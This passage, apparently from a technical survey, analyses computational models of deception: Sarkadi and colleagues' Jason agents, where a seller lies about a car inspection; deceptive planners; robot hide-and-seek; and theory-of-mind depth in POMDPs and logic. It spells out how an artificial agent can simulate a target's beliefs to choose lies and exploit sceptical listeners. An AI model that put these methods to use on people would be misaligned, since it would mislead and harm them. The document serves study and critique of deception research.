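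An image classifier is a harder case because it arguably holds no beliefs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested a classifier on images altered very slightly to make it choose the wrong label. It mislabelled a large fraction of them, even when the images were fed to it through a phone camera. Somebody intended the error, but the classifier only outputs a label and does not infer or plan anything from it. Artiga and Paternotte could still call this deception, because their functional account requires a misinformative state rather than a belief.

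Under the working definition, the better candidate for the target is an agent that uses the classifier's label. If the planner of a self-driving car receives the label "no stop sign" and drives on, the planner is the target, and the attacker reaches it through the classifier. If no agent uses the label, the attacker has caused a misclassification, and calling it deception adds nothing to that description.

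### Target, victim and beneficiary

The target is the agent the deceiver wants to mislead, the victim is whoever suffers harm, and the beneficiary is whoever gains. When a sales agent convinces a buyer that an unsafe car is safe, the buyer is the target and the dealership is the beneficiary. If the brakes then fail, the victims may include a passenger who never heard the agent's claim. A target need not be a victim, as when a secretary lies to someone to keep their surprise party secret.

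Sarkadi, Mei and Awad studied how people judge agents that deceive on someone else's behalf. They recruited 810 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the 424 who passed the attention checks, all of whom lived in the United States. Each participant read five stories about a deceiver at work: a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The deceiver was either a human or an AI throughout, and the participant was the beneficiary, the target or neither. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how permissible the deception was, how much they trusted the deceiver, how willing they were to use its services and how responsible each party was.

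Permissibility, trust and willingness to acquire the services did not differ significantly between human and AI deceivers, or between participants' roles. Participants in the target's position rated the deception 0.27 points less permissible than those with no stake in it, but that difference could easily be chance.

Participants held the beneficiary 0.53 points less responsible when the deceiver was an AI than when it was human (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.91). The researchers also write that participants placed less responsibility on the AI deceiver than on the human one, but the 0.30-point drop in their regression was not statistically significant.

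Participants who read about an AI could also blame its developers, which may have reduced the blame they gave the beneficiary. The human stories offered no such option. The sample was also not representative of the United States, and all the deceivers were doing their jobs. Still, if the result holds up, a company can avoid a little blame by having software rather than a salesman mislead its customers. That is a good reason to record the beneficiary in a model, even though the definition does not require a beneficiary.

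### Planning from the desired reaction

The car seller starts out knowing which false belief it wants to cause. A planner may have only a goal, and has to work out which false belief would help. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure for military simulations that works backwards from the opponent's reaction:

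1. The deceiver imagines that its opponent is cooperative, and finds behaviour by the opponent that would let it reach its goal.
2. It works out what the opponent would have to believe in order to behave that way.
3. It looks for uncertainties and biases that it could exploit to create those beliefs.
4. It builds a plan from these, carries it out, and plans again if events diverge too far from what it expected.

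Suppose the seller wants to sell the car today. A cooperative buyer would sign without calling a mechanic, and the real buyer would do the same if it believed the car was safe. It has not seen the inspection report and would take a pass as proof that the car is safe, so the seller says the car passed and hides the report.

Benke and colleagues report no experiments in their position paper. Christian had already built a planner, described in *Strategic Deception in Agents* (2004), for cases where one plan can satisfy both the deceiver and the target. The planner searches for such a plan, then chooses statements, true or false, that should lead the target to adopt it. It also makes sure the target won't discover a lie before doing what the deceiver wants.

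Christian's planner then searches for competing plans, which would suit the target at least as well but not serve the deceiver. It blocks each one with a further lie. If the buyer only needs a way to get to work, taking the train competes with buying the car, so the seller might add that the railway line is about to close. A single deception can therefore involve several false propositions, and the specification should list each with the change of belief the deceiver wants.

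### Signs of a badly specified target

A specification that mentions only the target's reaction is incomplete, because honest actions can produce the same reaction. "The seller gets the buyer to sign" could describe offering a discount or telling a lie. Benke and colleagues expect their planner to choose an honest plan if one reaches the goal without a costly deception. The specification also needs a proposition that could be found false. If the proposition is "this car has character", the modeller cannot tell whether the buyer has ended up with a false belief.

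Another bad sign is that the buyer ends up with the same belief when the seller does nothing. The seller's act then made no difference, and the modeller may have left out the buyer's initial belief. Researchers who specify the target only after a run, by listing everyone with a false belief, will include bystanders and leave out anyone who saw through the attempt.

Another check is to replace the buyer with one who believes the opposite of whatever the seller says, and to tell the seller about the change. If the seller still says that the car passed, its choice of message did not depend on what the buyer would infer, so the buyer in the specification is only a listener, not a target.

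## How to build the model of the target's mind, with a full worked run

Sarkadi and colleagues require a model of the target's mind because, without one, a deceiver could cause a false belief only by luck. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, reach a similar requirement for the listener. Their listener believes P and hears a speaker assert the opposite. The listener should offer evidence if the speaker is honestly mistaken, but find out what the speaker is after if the speaker is lying. To choose between these responses, the listener has to decide what the speaker believes and why it spoke.

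| What the listener thinks the speaker believes | The speaker has an ulterior motive | The speaker has none |
|---|---|---|
| P | Lying | Misspeaking |
| Neither P nor not-P | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| Not-P | Paltering (misleading with a truth) | False belief |

They use "ulterior motive" to mean any goal that the speaker ranks above the norm of saying only what it believes. This is broader than the ulterior goal in the 2019 definition because it includes the wish to cause a false belief. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac apply the distinctions to a used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition. A buyer who finds that the wheels are sound still doesn't know whether the remark was honest, because the salesman may have made it to distract the buyer from the engine.

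In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell extended the requirement to deceivers. He said that anyone who recognises or engages in deception needs to represent their own and other people's beliefs and goals, as well as ulterior motives and the norms those motives override.

The argument for modelling another agent's mind is stronger for listeners than for deceivers. A listener can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake only by what the speaker believes and wants. A deceptive seller could repeat a trick that has worked before without representing any belief, but a seller that knows which rules a buyer accepts can also predict the effect of a remark it has never tried.

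### The stored model and the simulation

Theory-theory and simulation theory are the two main accounts of how people understand one another. According to theory-theory, people have something like a theory of how minds work, and use it to form and test hypotheses about what others think. According to simulation theory, they put themselves in the other person's place and see what they themselves would conclude. The two are competing explanations of human psychology, but a program can use both methods, as the deceiver in the 2019 paper does.

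In the car sale, the stored model records that the buyer treats a passed inspection as proof of safety and has no opinion on whether this car passed. The seller can use these entries to simulate the effect of every possible answer before it replies.

Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, had already built an agent that could lie, bullshit and deceive, but the agent assumed complete certainty and did not simulate deceptive acts to find the best one. The 2019 model adds that simulation and a way to handle uncertainty about the target.

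In the 2019 paper, the modeller writes the stored model by hand. A deceiver that meets strangers needs another way to fill it. Isaac and Bridewell's agents assume that others share their beliefs, and store only the exceptions. This default saves memory, but a deceiver has to override it for the fact it wants to hide. A seller that knows the car failed would otherwise assume that the buyer knows too, and would see no point in lying, so it needs an explicit entry recording that the buyer doesn't know the result. The default does not extend to goals, so the seller doesn't assume that the buyer also wants the dealership to make a sale.

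Agents can also fill in the model as they talk, using rules set out in *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (2018). When the buyer asks whether the car passed, the seller records that the buyer wants to know. When the seller answers, it records what it expects the buyer to believe now, with a label for how likely that is. In *Distributed Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, da Silva, Rocha and colleagues propose that agents share these models with one another. A seller could then learn from a colleague what a buyer already knows, though it would also pick up the colleague's mistakes.

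Isaac and Bridewell have an agent simulate others with its own rules of inference, and the deceiver in the 2019 paper assumes that its target is rational. Both approaches work only if the target reasons well. Sarkadi and colleagues mention a "lying machine" that Clark described in 2010, which builds arguments on fallacies people commonly fall for. To deceive this way, an agent has to include the target's bad inferences in its stored model.

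### Writing the model in Jason

Sarkadi and colleagues call their deceiver Donald and their target Ivan. Here Donald is the seller (s) and Ivan the buyer (b), and both are programs. As before, p is "the car passed its inspection" and q is "the car is safe". In the agent language Jason, Donald's stored model of Ivan can contain entries like these:

| Entry | What Donald believes |
|---|---|
| `believes(ivan, p)` | Ivan believes that the car passed |
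| `believes(ivan, ¬p)` | Ivan believes that the car did not pass |
| `¬believes(ivan, p)` | Ivan does not believe that the car passed |
| `¬believes(ivan, ¬p)` | Ivan does not believe that the car failed |
| `believes(ivan, inference(q, p))` | Ivan would infer from a pass that the car is safe |

The conclusion comes first inside `inference`, which is easy to get wrong. Donald derives further entries with rules, in which `:-` means "if" and capitalised words are variables:

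```
ignorant_about(Ag, Prop) :- ¬believes(Ag, Prop) & ¬believes(Ag, ¬Prop).
believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P).
implies(believes(Ag, N), believes(Ag, C)) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, N)).
believes(Ag, Prop) :- Prop[source(Ag)].
```

Under the first rule, an agent is ignorant about a proposition if it believes neither the proposition nor its negation. The symbol ¬ marks something Donald believes is false, so he needs both the third and the fourth entry in the table to conclude that Ivan is ignorant about the inspection. If Donald has no entries about Ivan's view of the inspection, he doesn't know what Ivan believes, so the rule gives no result. The paper has a separate rule for that case, which uses the weaker `not` to check only that an entry is missing.

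The modeller also has to keep Ivan from applying negation as failure to p. Otherwise Ivan, unable to derive that the car passed, would conclude that it had failed and have no reason to ask.

The second rule carries out the simulation step: if Ivan believes P and would infer C from P, then Ivan believes C. The third lets Donald reason backwards. If Donald wants Ivan to believe that the car is safe, it works out that Ivan would infer this from believing that the car passed, then looks for a way to make Ivan believe that the car passed.

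The last rule assumes that other agents believe whatever they say. This is a sensible default among honest agents, but a deceiver should be more careful. If Ivan bluffed that a mechanic had already found the brakes worn, Donald would wrongly add that belief to its model of Ivan and plan around it.

### The three procedures

Two of the procedures take their names from Information Manipulation Theory 2, a 2014 theory by McCornack and colleagues of how people deceive by manipulating information. The theory draws on the Mannheim School's psychological work on how people produce speech. In *pars pro toto* ("the part for the whole"), a speaker selects just enough information to convey the full meaning. In *totum ex parte* ("the whole from the part"), a listener works out the full meaning from limited information and its context. Sarkadi and colleagues assign the first process to the deceiver and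 the second to the target.

Donald's simulation, Simulate ToM, takes a possible message m, the belief Donald wants to cause and the stored model M. It assumes that Ivan will believe the message, and checks whether the desired belief would follow:

$$M \cup \{m\} \models q$$

The formula does not test whether the message contradicts something Ivan already believes. If Ivan had seen the failed inspection report, adding "it passed" would still yield q in the formula. The Jason version guards against this with its ignorance rule, which requires that Ivan be ignorant about p.

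Pars Pro Toto, which chooses Donald's answer, has four steps:

1. Donald takes one of its available answers and simulates Ivan's reaction.
2. If Ivan would form the desired belief, Donald estimates its chance of success and compares this with a threshold.
3. If the estimate reaches the threshold, Donald adopts that answer. It then goes through the remaining answers in the same way, and a later one that qualifies replaces an earlier one.
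4. If no answer qualifies, Donald picks at random from those that would not produce the desired belief.

Ivan runs Totum Ex Parte to find out what it wants to know:

1. Ivan is ignorant about p but believes that Donald knows, so it asks.
2. When the answer arrives, Ivan compares its trust in Donald with a threshold. If trust is high enough, Ivan believes the answer. Otherwise, it believes the opposite.
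3. If Ivan now believes p, it checks whether q follows from its beliefs, and whether q would still follow without p. It concludes q only if it needs p to get there.

The check in the third step ensures that Ivan's conclusion depends on what it has come to believe about the inspection. But Ivan does not simulate Donald. Its stored model includes only that Donald knows the result, and nothing about Donald wanting to make a sale. Isaac and Bridewell's account would let the buyer represent that motive, though they advise listeners to infer only as much about a speaker as they need to choose a response. A buyer who will take the car to a mechanic anyway does not need to decide whether the seller is lying or bullshitting. Sarkadi and colleagues leave modelling a target that simulates the deceiver to later work. *AVCORP* (2026) also works from the target's perspective, using communication theory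 and theory of mind to identify and resist deception.

Pars Pro Toto uses only the available answers, the stored model, the desire and the threshold. It does not use Donald's own beliefs about the car, so a seller who sincerely thought the car was safe, and wanted Ivan to think so too, would go through the same steps. The procedure is therefore a general method of persuasion. The run counts as deception only because the modeller has also given Donald the belief that the car is unsafe. Anyone who reuses the code should add a check for that belief.

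The fourth step can also go wrong. Suppose the car passed its inspection, but the brakes have since failed and Donald knows it. "It passed" is now both true and misleading. If Donald judges the deception too risky, Pars Pro Toto selects the only other answer, "it failed", which is a lie. Under the Jason rules, an agent that decides against deception instead reports what it believes about p, so Donald says "it passed" and a trusting Ivan concludes that the car is safe. To avoid misleading Ivan, Donald would need a third answer, such as "it passed, but the brakes have failed since".

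### Donald and Ivan

In the worked run, the car failed and Donald knows it. Donald believes the car is unsafe but wants Ivan to believe it is safe. Donald can answer "it passed" or "it failed", and correctly believes that Ivan accepts "if p then q". Ivan has no belief about p, wants to know whether p is true, and believes that Donald knows.

The run also needs numbers, some of which come from Interpersonal Deception Theory. Buller and Burgoon developed this theory in 1996 to explain how social constraints affect people's ability to deceive and to detect deception. Sarkadi and colleagues use two of its factors, trust and communicative skill. They leave out a third, cognitive load, which is how much information a deceiver can handle before it starts to give itself away. They then add Donald's confidence in its stored model. In this run the values are:

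- Trust (α), how far Ivan trusts Donald's answers: 0.4.
- Skill (β), how well Donald can read that trust: 0.8.
- Confidence (γ), how sure Donald is of its stored model of Ivan: 0.8.

Donald estimates its chance of success (θ) by multiplying them:

$$\theta = \alpha \times \beta \times \gamma = 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.256$$

Each agent also has a profile that sets its threshold. A reckless Donald attempts deception if its estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. A credulous Ivan believes an answer if trust is at least 0.25, and a sceptical one only if it is at least 0.75.

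With a cautious Donald and a sceptical Ivan, the run goes as follows:

1. Ivan asks whether the car passed its inspection.
2. Donald simulates "it failed". Ivan would believe that the car failed, and would not conclude that it is safe.
3. Donald simulates "it passed". Ivan would believe this, apply its rule and conclude that the car is safe, which is what Donald wants.
4. Donald estimates its chance of success at 0.256.
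5. This is below 0.75, so Donald gives up the plan and truthfully answers "it failed".
6. Ivan's trust of 0.4 is also below 0.75. Ivan takes the answer for a lie and concludes that the car passed.
7. Ivan applies its rule and concludes that the car is safe.

Changing only the profiles gives four different outcomes:

| Donald | Ivan | Donald's answer | What Ivan believes about the inspection | Does Ivan conclude that the car is safe? | Outcome |
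|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | "It failed" | It passed | Yes | Unintended deception |
| Cautious | Credulous | "It failed" | It failed | No | Honest answer believed |
| Reckless | Sceptical | "It passed" | It failed | No | Failed attempt |
| Reckless | Credulous | "It passed" | It passed | Yes | Successful deception |

Scepticism protects Ivan when Donald is reckless but misleads it when Donald is cautious. In the third row, Ivan learns the truth about the inspection from Donald's lie.

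With these values, "it passed" always deceives a credulous Ivan and never a sceptical one. Donald's estimate is 0.256 in both cases because it doesn't take Ivan's profile into account, so it is not the rate at which the lie would work.

The reckless Donald's estimate is only just above the threshold for lying. If its skill were 0.78 instead of 0.8, the estimate would be 0.2496, just under the threshold, and Donald would tell the truth. The sceptical Ivan would then form the false belief and the credulous Ivan would not, reversing both results.

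Sarkadi and colleagues also run their own car sale, in which Donald is reckless and Ivan is sceptical. Trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8. Donald's estimate is about 0.51, so Donald tells Ivan that an unsafe BMW is safe. Ivan trusts Donald enough to believe this and concludes that it should buy the car. With the same numbers, a cautious Donald would have told the truth and Ivan would have believed it.

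### When an honest answer deceives

The first outcome in the table meets the paper's criterion for success, because Ivan ends up with the false belief that Donald wanted it to have. But it isn't deception under the paper's definition, because Donald had dropped its plan to cause that belief. Donald expected that Ivan would not conclude from the answer "it failed" that the car was safe, so Donald neither aimed to cause the false belief nor foresaw it as a side effect.

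Sarkadi and colleagues' table of outcomes marks this unintended deception as a "yes" for deception, with an asterisk. Their diagram of the possible plays labels the same outcome a failure, because Donald tried not to deceive Ivan and Ivan was deceived anyway.

A better criterion would require both an attempt and a result caused by it. Here, that means Donald chose its answer because the simulation predicted that Ivan would conclude q, and Ivan then concluded q because it believed that answer. A researcher can check the attempt in the log of Pars Pro Toto and the result in the log of Totum Ex Parte. Only the last of the four outcomes meets this criterion.

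Anyone checking the logs should also read the messages. Jason labels each belief with its source. Under the paper's rule, an agent that distrusts an answer stores the opposite of what it heard, still labelled with the speaker's name. After the first run, Ivan's memory contains "the car passed, source: Donald", although Donald said that it failed. An investigator who read only Ivan's beliefs would think Donald had said the car passed, and would accuse it of a lie it did not tell.

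Unintended deception occurs in this model because Ivan treats an answer it distrusts as false. In the Gizmodo interview, Bridewell says that people typically hold information "in abeyance" and judge it by its source, context and content. If Ivan instead remained ignorant when it distrusted an answer, it would not conclude from Donald's honest answer that the car is safe, and could ask a mechanic. But it would also no longer learn that the car had failed from the reckless Donald's lie.

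Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that scepticism can harm a target. Their results support the narrower claim that believing the opposite of whatever a distrusted speaker says is harmful. A credulous Ivan makes the same mistake if its trust falls below 0.25. At a trust of 0.2, it would reject a truthful "it failed" and conclude that the car is safe. The paper also counts this case as deception, but doesn't mark it with the asterisk.

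If Donald knew that Ivan would believe the opposite of its answer, it could say "it failed" as a double bluff. Donald's words and its beliefs about the car would be the same as in the first run, but this would be deception because its model of Ivan, and so its reason for choosing the answer, would have changed. Sarkadi and colleagues say that exploiting a sceptic in this way requires a more deeply nested model than theirs, but in this one case Donald would only need to store the rule that Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald says.

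Donald's estimate ignores the possibility that Ivan will believe the opposite of what it is told, even when trust is low. Suppose a trust of 0.4 means a 40 per cent chance that Ivan believes the answer and a 60 per cent chance that it believes the opposite. The chance that Ivan thinks the car is safe would then be 0.4 if Donald says "it passed" and 0.6 if Donald says "it failed". So if Donald wanted only to make Ivan falsely believe that the car is safe, it would do better to tell the truth and say "it failed".

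### Where the numbers come from

Sarkadi and colleagues supply the values for trust, skill and confidence without modelling how to compute them. They refer readers to earlier work on computing trust and aim only to show that one can model deception given such values. The run therefore shows how the values affect Donald's decision, but gives no evidence of how often real agents would deceive.

The multiplication is harder to justify. The paper describes Donald's estimate of trust as conditional on its skill, but then multiplies the factors as if they were independent. If the three numbers are the probabilities of events that must all happen for the deception to succeed, their product of 0.256 is correct only if the events are independent. Depending on how the events are related, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The reckless threshold of 0.25 lies within that range, so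 whether the reckless Donald lies depends on the assumption of independence.

In the formula, lower skill always reduces Donald's estimate of Ivan's trust. With a skill of 0.8, he estimates it at 0.32 when it is really 0.4. Skill is supposed to measure how well Donald reads Ivan's trust, so lower skill should cause larger errors in both directions. Because the formula only produces underestimates, bad judges of trust become more honest in this model, and it cannot represent an unskilled liar who overestimates how much others trust him.

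Since none of the factors can be greater than 1, the estimate cannot exceed trust. A cautious Donald lies only if its estimate is at least 0.75. Trust must then be at least 0.75 too, which is enough for even a sceptical Ivan to believe Donald, so a cautious Donald's lies never fail. For the same reason, a reckless Donald never fails against a credulous Ivan, so an attempt can fail only when a reckless Donald faces a sceptical Ivan.

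The paper lists sixteen combinations of profiles, trust levels and estimates, and notes that three cannot occur because the estimate would be higher than trust allows. Of the other thirteen, eight end with Ivan forming the false belief, and in four of those eight Donald told the truth. If the combinations were equally common, anyone who counted every false belief as a deception would accuse Donald twice as often as they should.

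Donald could also be completely sure of its stored model of Ivan and still be wrong. Suppose Ivan knows that this inspection doesn't cover the brakes, and so doesn't accept "if the car passed, it is safe". If Donald says that the car passed, Ivan believes it but draws no conclusion about safety. In the paper's results, however, Donald's stored model is correct in every run, and the only attempt that fails does so because Ivan distrusts the answer.

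## How detailed and how deep the model of the opponent must be

Donald deceives Ivan using a model of Ivan's mind that contains one rule of inference and is one level deep. A modeller can add detail to such a model, such as what the target can perceive and stands to gain, or add depth, so that it includes the target's own model of the deceiver. Both take more computation, and extra depth can leave an agent worse off, so the modeller has to decide how much of each the deception requires.

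### A thin model: actions, payoffs and sensors

Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* gives robots a model with very little depth. In the running example, a robot on a military base has to hide from attackers. The robot keeps a "partner model" of whoever it is dealing with, which lists features for recognising the partner, the partner's possible actions, and the partner's payoff from each combination of actions.

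The robot first decides whether to deceive, and does so only if its own payoff depends heavily on what the partner does and their interests conflict. In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated payoff tables, 19.1 per cent met these conditions, and an agent that deceived in those cases earned significantly more than one that never did. But the simulation simply let the deceiver swap the payoffs its partner saw, so it measures what a successful deception is worth without testing how to achieve one.

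The robot predicts how each false signal it could leave would change the expectations of its partner, the searcher. Suppose it hides in the left corridor and leaves heat, sound and tracks in the right one. It calculates that a searcher who notices all three would think it 93 per cent likely that the robot is on the right. Finding the robot is worth 10 points to the searcher, so in the revised model searching the right corridor has an expected value of about 9.3 points, and searching each of the others about 0.3.

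Wagner and Arkin tested this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with three corridors. There were eight kinds of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including none. Before choosing one type of false signal, the hider could ask the seeker up to three questions about its sensors, which the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped in 78 per cent of games when it asked no questions and in 95 per cent when it asked all three.

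The paper reports thirty runs for each number of questions, but no whole number of successes out of thirty comes to 78 or 95 per cent. Those percentages and the reported error margins, which shrink from 5 points to 3, would fit about 240 games, or thirty for each kind of seeker. With only thirty games, the margins should be about 15 and 8 points, and the benefit of asking questions would be much less certain.

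An escape also meant only that the seeker searched the wrong corridor. A seeker without sensors could not notice any signal, but it still searched the wrong corridor about 66 per cent of the time because it was guessing among three. If the eight kinds of seeker were equally common and every seeker that noticed a signal was misled by it, the hider would escape in about 96 per cent of games. With three questions, the hider came very close to that limit.

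In a second experiment, with real robots, the hider drove towards one hiding place, knocked over a coloured marker on the way and then turned off to another. The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, but guessing would have produced about 13 such errors, so the total is weak evidence. The 13 trials in which the hider knocked over the intended markers are stronger evidence. The seeker was wrong in all of them, a result guessing would produce about once in 200 attempts. It chose correctly in five of the seven trials in which the hider knocked over the wrong markers.

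The hider predicts the probability the seeker will assign to each corridor after seeing the tracks. This prediction is a belief about a belief, so it satisfies the third requirement, a model of the target's mind, in a small way. A list of actions and payoffs would not be enough. From such a list, the hider could learn that the seeker wants to find it, but not that tracks on the right will send the seeker there.

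The hide-and-seek experiment, however, varied what the hider knew about the seeker's sensors, which belong to the seeker's body, rather than this part. Wagner and Arkin conclude that their results link theory of mind to successful deception. The narrower conclusion is that a deceiver should find out what its target can perceive, since a false trail won't mislead a seeker that cannot see it.

### What each level represents

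Wagner and Arkin mention that a seeker might know that the tracks are fake, that the hider might know this, and so on without end, but their model includes none of these steps. Researchers who want to include some of them often use the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes a single agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time. In the interactive version, the unknown state also includes the other agents' types. A type combines what an opponent wants with what it believes, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

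Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, number the levels from −1. In the car trade they might look like this:

| Level | What the agent represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | No other minds | A buyer goes straight to the car it likes best |
| 0 | What a level −1 agent wants, judged from its actions | A seller sees the buyer cross town for a red car and raises the price |
| 1 | What a level 0 agent believes about it | A buyer looks at a blue car first, so that the seller will think it cares less about the red one |
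| 2 | How a level 1 agent plans to influence its beliefs | A seller pays little attention to which car the buyer looks at first |

After each action $a$, an agent revises the probability of every type $\theta$ on its list, given the history $h$ of the interaction:

$$b(\theta \mid h, a) \propto P(a \mid \theta, h)\, b(\theta \mid h)$$

A shallower agent misreads a deeper one because the formula only redistributes probability among the types on the agent's list. A level 0 seller's list contains only level −1 buyers. When a level 1 buyer looks at the blue car, the seller attributes the act to whichever level −1 buyer fits it best, presumably one who likes blue cars. More evidence does not help, because the seller gave a level 1 buyer zero probability from the start.

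The seller cannot just add the missing type to its list of possible buyers. A level 1 buyer models the seller, so a seller that represented this buyer would also have to represent itself as the buyer sees it. That would make it a level 2 seller, and its list would then lack level 3 buyers. Any agent that stops at a finite level likewise has no model of opponents one level above it.

### Buyers who hide their tastes

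Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, built a small market to see what agents at successive levels do to one another. A buyer stands between an apple and an orange and walks to one of them. It gains the fruit's value to it, minus the distance it walked. The seller watches, tries to infer the buyer's tastes, and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

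The buyers in the simulation choose with some randomness, but an example can be worked by hand without it. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0 and the orange at 10.

| | Level −1 buyer | Level 1 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to | The orange: 10 − 9 = 1 | The apple: 0 − 1 = −1 |
| What a level 0 seller concludes | The orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer | The apple is worth at least 1, so the orange is worth at most 9 |
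| Price of the orange | 9 | 5 |
| Buys | The orange: 10 − 9 = 1 | The orange: 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

Once the buyer has taken the apple, the seller thinks the buyer could value it at anything from 1 to 10. To set a price, the seller multiplies each possible price $m$ by the chance that the buyer values the apple at least that highly, $(10-m)/9$. The product is greatest at $m = 5$, so the seller charges 5, which leaves 5 for the orange.

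The level 1 buyer gives up 2 points on the walk and saves 4 on the price. It also leaves the seller believing that the orange is worth no more than 9 to the buyer, which the buyer knows is false. Nobody programmed the buyer to deceive. It maximises its reward, and its model of the seller predicts that a detour will increase that reward. The false belief is still an aim under the test for aims and side effects, because the buyer would have walked to the orange if it had expected the seller's belief and prices to stay the same.

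A level 2 seller knows that a level 1 buyer will take an apple this close whether it likes apples or not, so it learns nothing from that choice and sets prices as if it had not seen it. But if the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer really prefers that fruit. A level 3 buyer facing this seller behaves much like a level 1 buyer and manages only small deceptions, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away.

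Alon and colleagues use three quantities from information theory to describe what happens. The first is the mutual information between the buyer's tastes $r$ and its first choice $a$:

$$I(r;a) = H(a) - H(a \mid r)$$

Here $H(a)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the choice, in bits, and $H(a \mid r)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the buyer's tastes. In the version without randomness, a level −1 buyer reveals 1 bit when the fruits are equally far away. When the apple is 1 step away, such a buyer reveals about 0.47 bits on average, because only one in ten would walk to the orange. The level 1 buyer always takes the apple at that distance, so it reveals 0 bits.

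The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs after and before the buyer's choice, which measures how much those beliefs change. A level 0 seller who sees a buyer walk 9 steps for an orange narrows the possible values to a tenth of their range, a shift of about 3.3 bits. If the buyer chooses a nearby apple instead, the shift is only 0.15 bits. A level 2 seller's beliefs don't change when the buyer chooses the nearby apple, which the paper calls scepticism. The third quantity compares how the buyer behaves with how the seller assumes it behaves. The difference is large between a level 1 buyer and a level 0 seller, and much smaller between a level 3 buyer and a level 2 seller.

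None of these numbers alone measures the amount of deception. A buyer who takes every nearby apple reveals 0 bits to everyone. This withholds information from the level 2 seller but deceives the level 0 seller, who forms a false belief about any buyer who dislikes apples. A modeller therefore has to look at what the seller concludes as well as what the buyer reveals.

### When a deeper model does harm

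So far the deeper agent has always done at least as well as the shallower one. That holds when each agent is right about the other's level. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an agent is wrong about the other's level.

The game is a repeated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses. One type of level −1 sender makes random offers. The other haggles, offering less after an acceptance and more after a refusal, until it reaches the smallest share it is prepared to keep.

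A level 0 receiver can tell a haggler from a random sender almost at once, because the haggler opens with an offer of about zero. The receiver refuses a haggler's offers until they improve. With a random sender, it accepts any offer that meets its own minimum, since refusing would change nothing. A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which no haggler would do, and then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so even a long run of low offers does not count against the receiver's belief that the sender is random.

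A level 2 receiver recognises the pretence. It refuses low offers as though its minimum were higher than it is, and so gets more from the sender. But it also expects this pretence from every sender, so it takes five rounds on average to accept that a truly random sender is random, compared with two for the level 0 receiver.

The receiver loses more by misjudging the haggler. An opening offer of zero doesn't fit the level 1 sender it expects, so it concludes that the sender must be random and accepts most of what it is offered. But the haggler raises its offers only after a refusal, so the receiver keeps collecting small sums and never makes the refusal that would reveal its mistake.

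Alon and colleagues suggest that something similar may lie behind paranoia, in which people see hostile intentions in innocent behaviour. Their evidence is a simulation, and they propose using the game as an experiment with people. For modellers, the more immediate concern is the program's assumption that an agent's opponent is either exactly one level below it or the random sender. A level 2 receiver that also considered the haggler a possible opponent could have recognised it. Deeper reasoning harmed the agent here because it gave up the simpler explanations when it acquired the more complicated one.

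### Lies that the listener cannot follow

Top and colleagues avoid that assumption in their 2026 logic. They attach a depth to every belief: $B_i^l \varphi$ means that agent $i$, reasoning at depth $l$, believes $\varphi$. An agent may reason at several depths at once, up to some maximum, and need not be sure how deeply somebody else reasons. The main restriction is

$$B_i^m B_j^l \bot \quad \text{for } l \geq m,\ i \neq j$$

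where $\bot$ stands for a contradiction. At depth $m$, agent $i$ has no usable model of another agent who reasons at depth $m$ or deeper. The logic expresses this by having $i$ treat the other as someone who believes everything, contradictions included.

Depth in the logic counts changes of perspective from one agent to another. "The seller believes that the buyer believes the car is safe" takes one change for the seller. An agent's thoughts about its own beliefs take none, because experiments suggest that people find reasoning about others harder than reasoning about themselves. Depth in the logic is one higher than the equivalent level in the fruit market's interactive POMDP, because a level 0 seller in the market works out what a buyer wants, whereas an agent at depth 0 in the logic can reason only about facts and visible behaviour.

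In the paper's main example, agent $a$ knows that $p$ is true, and agent $b$ does not know whether it is. Agent $a$ lies by saying "I do not believe $p$". Because $b$ reasons at depth 0, it cannot represent what $a$ believes, so it ignores the statement and stays as uncertain about $p$ as it was. A listener who reasoned more deeply and trusted $a$ would have formed a false belief about what $a$ believes, and perhaps about $p$ as well.

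Shallow reasoning made the sellers and receivers above easy to exploit, but it protects the listener here because the liar in the logic chose a statement that the listener could not process. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the level 1 sender chose a disguise that its victim considered possible. A car seller facing a buyer at depth 0 should say "the car passed", and would gain nothing from "I believe the car passed".

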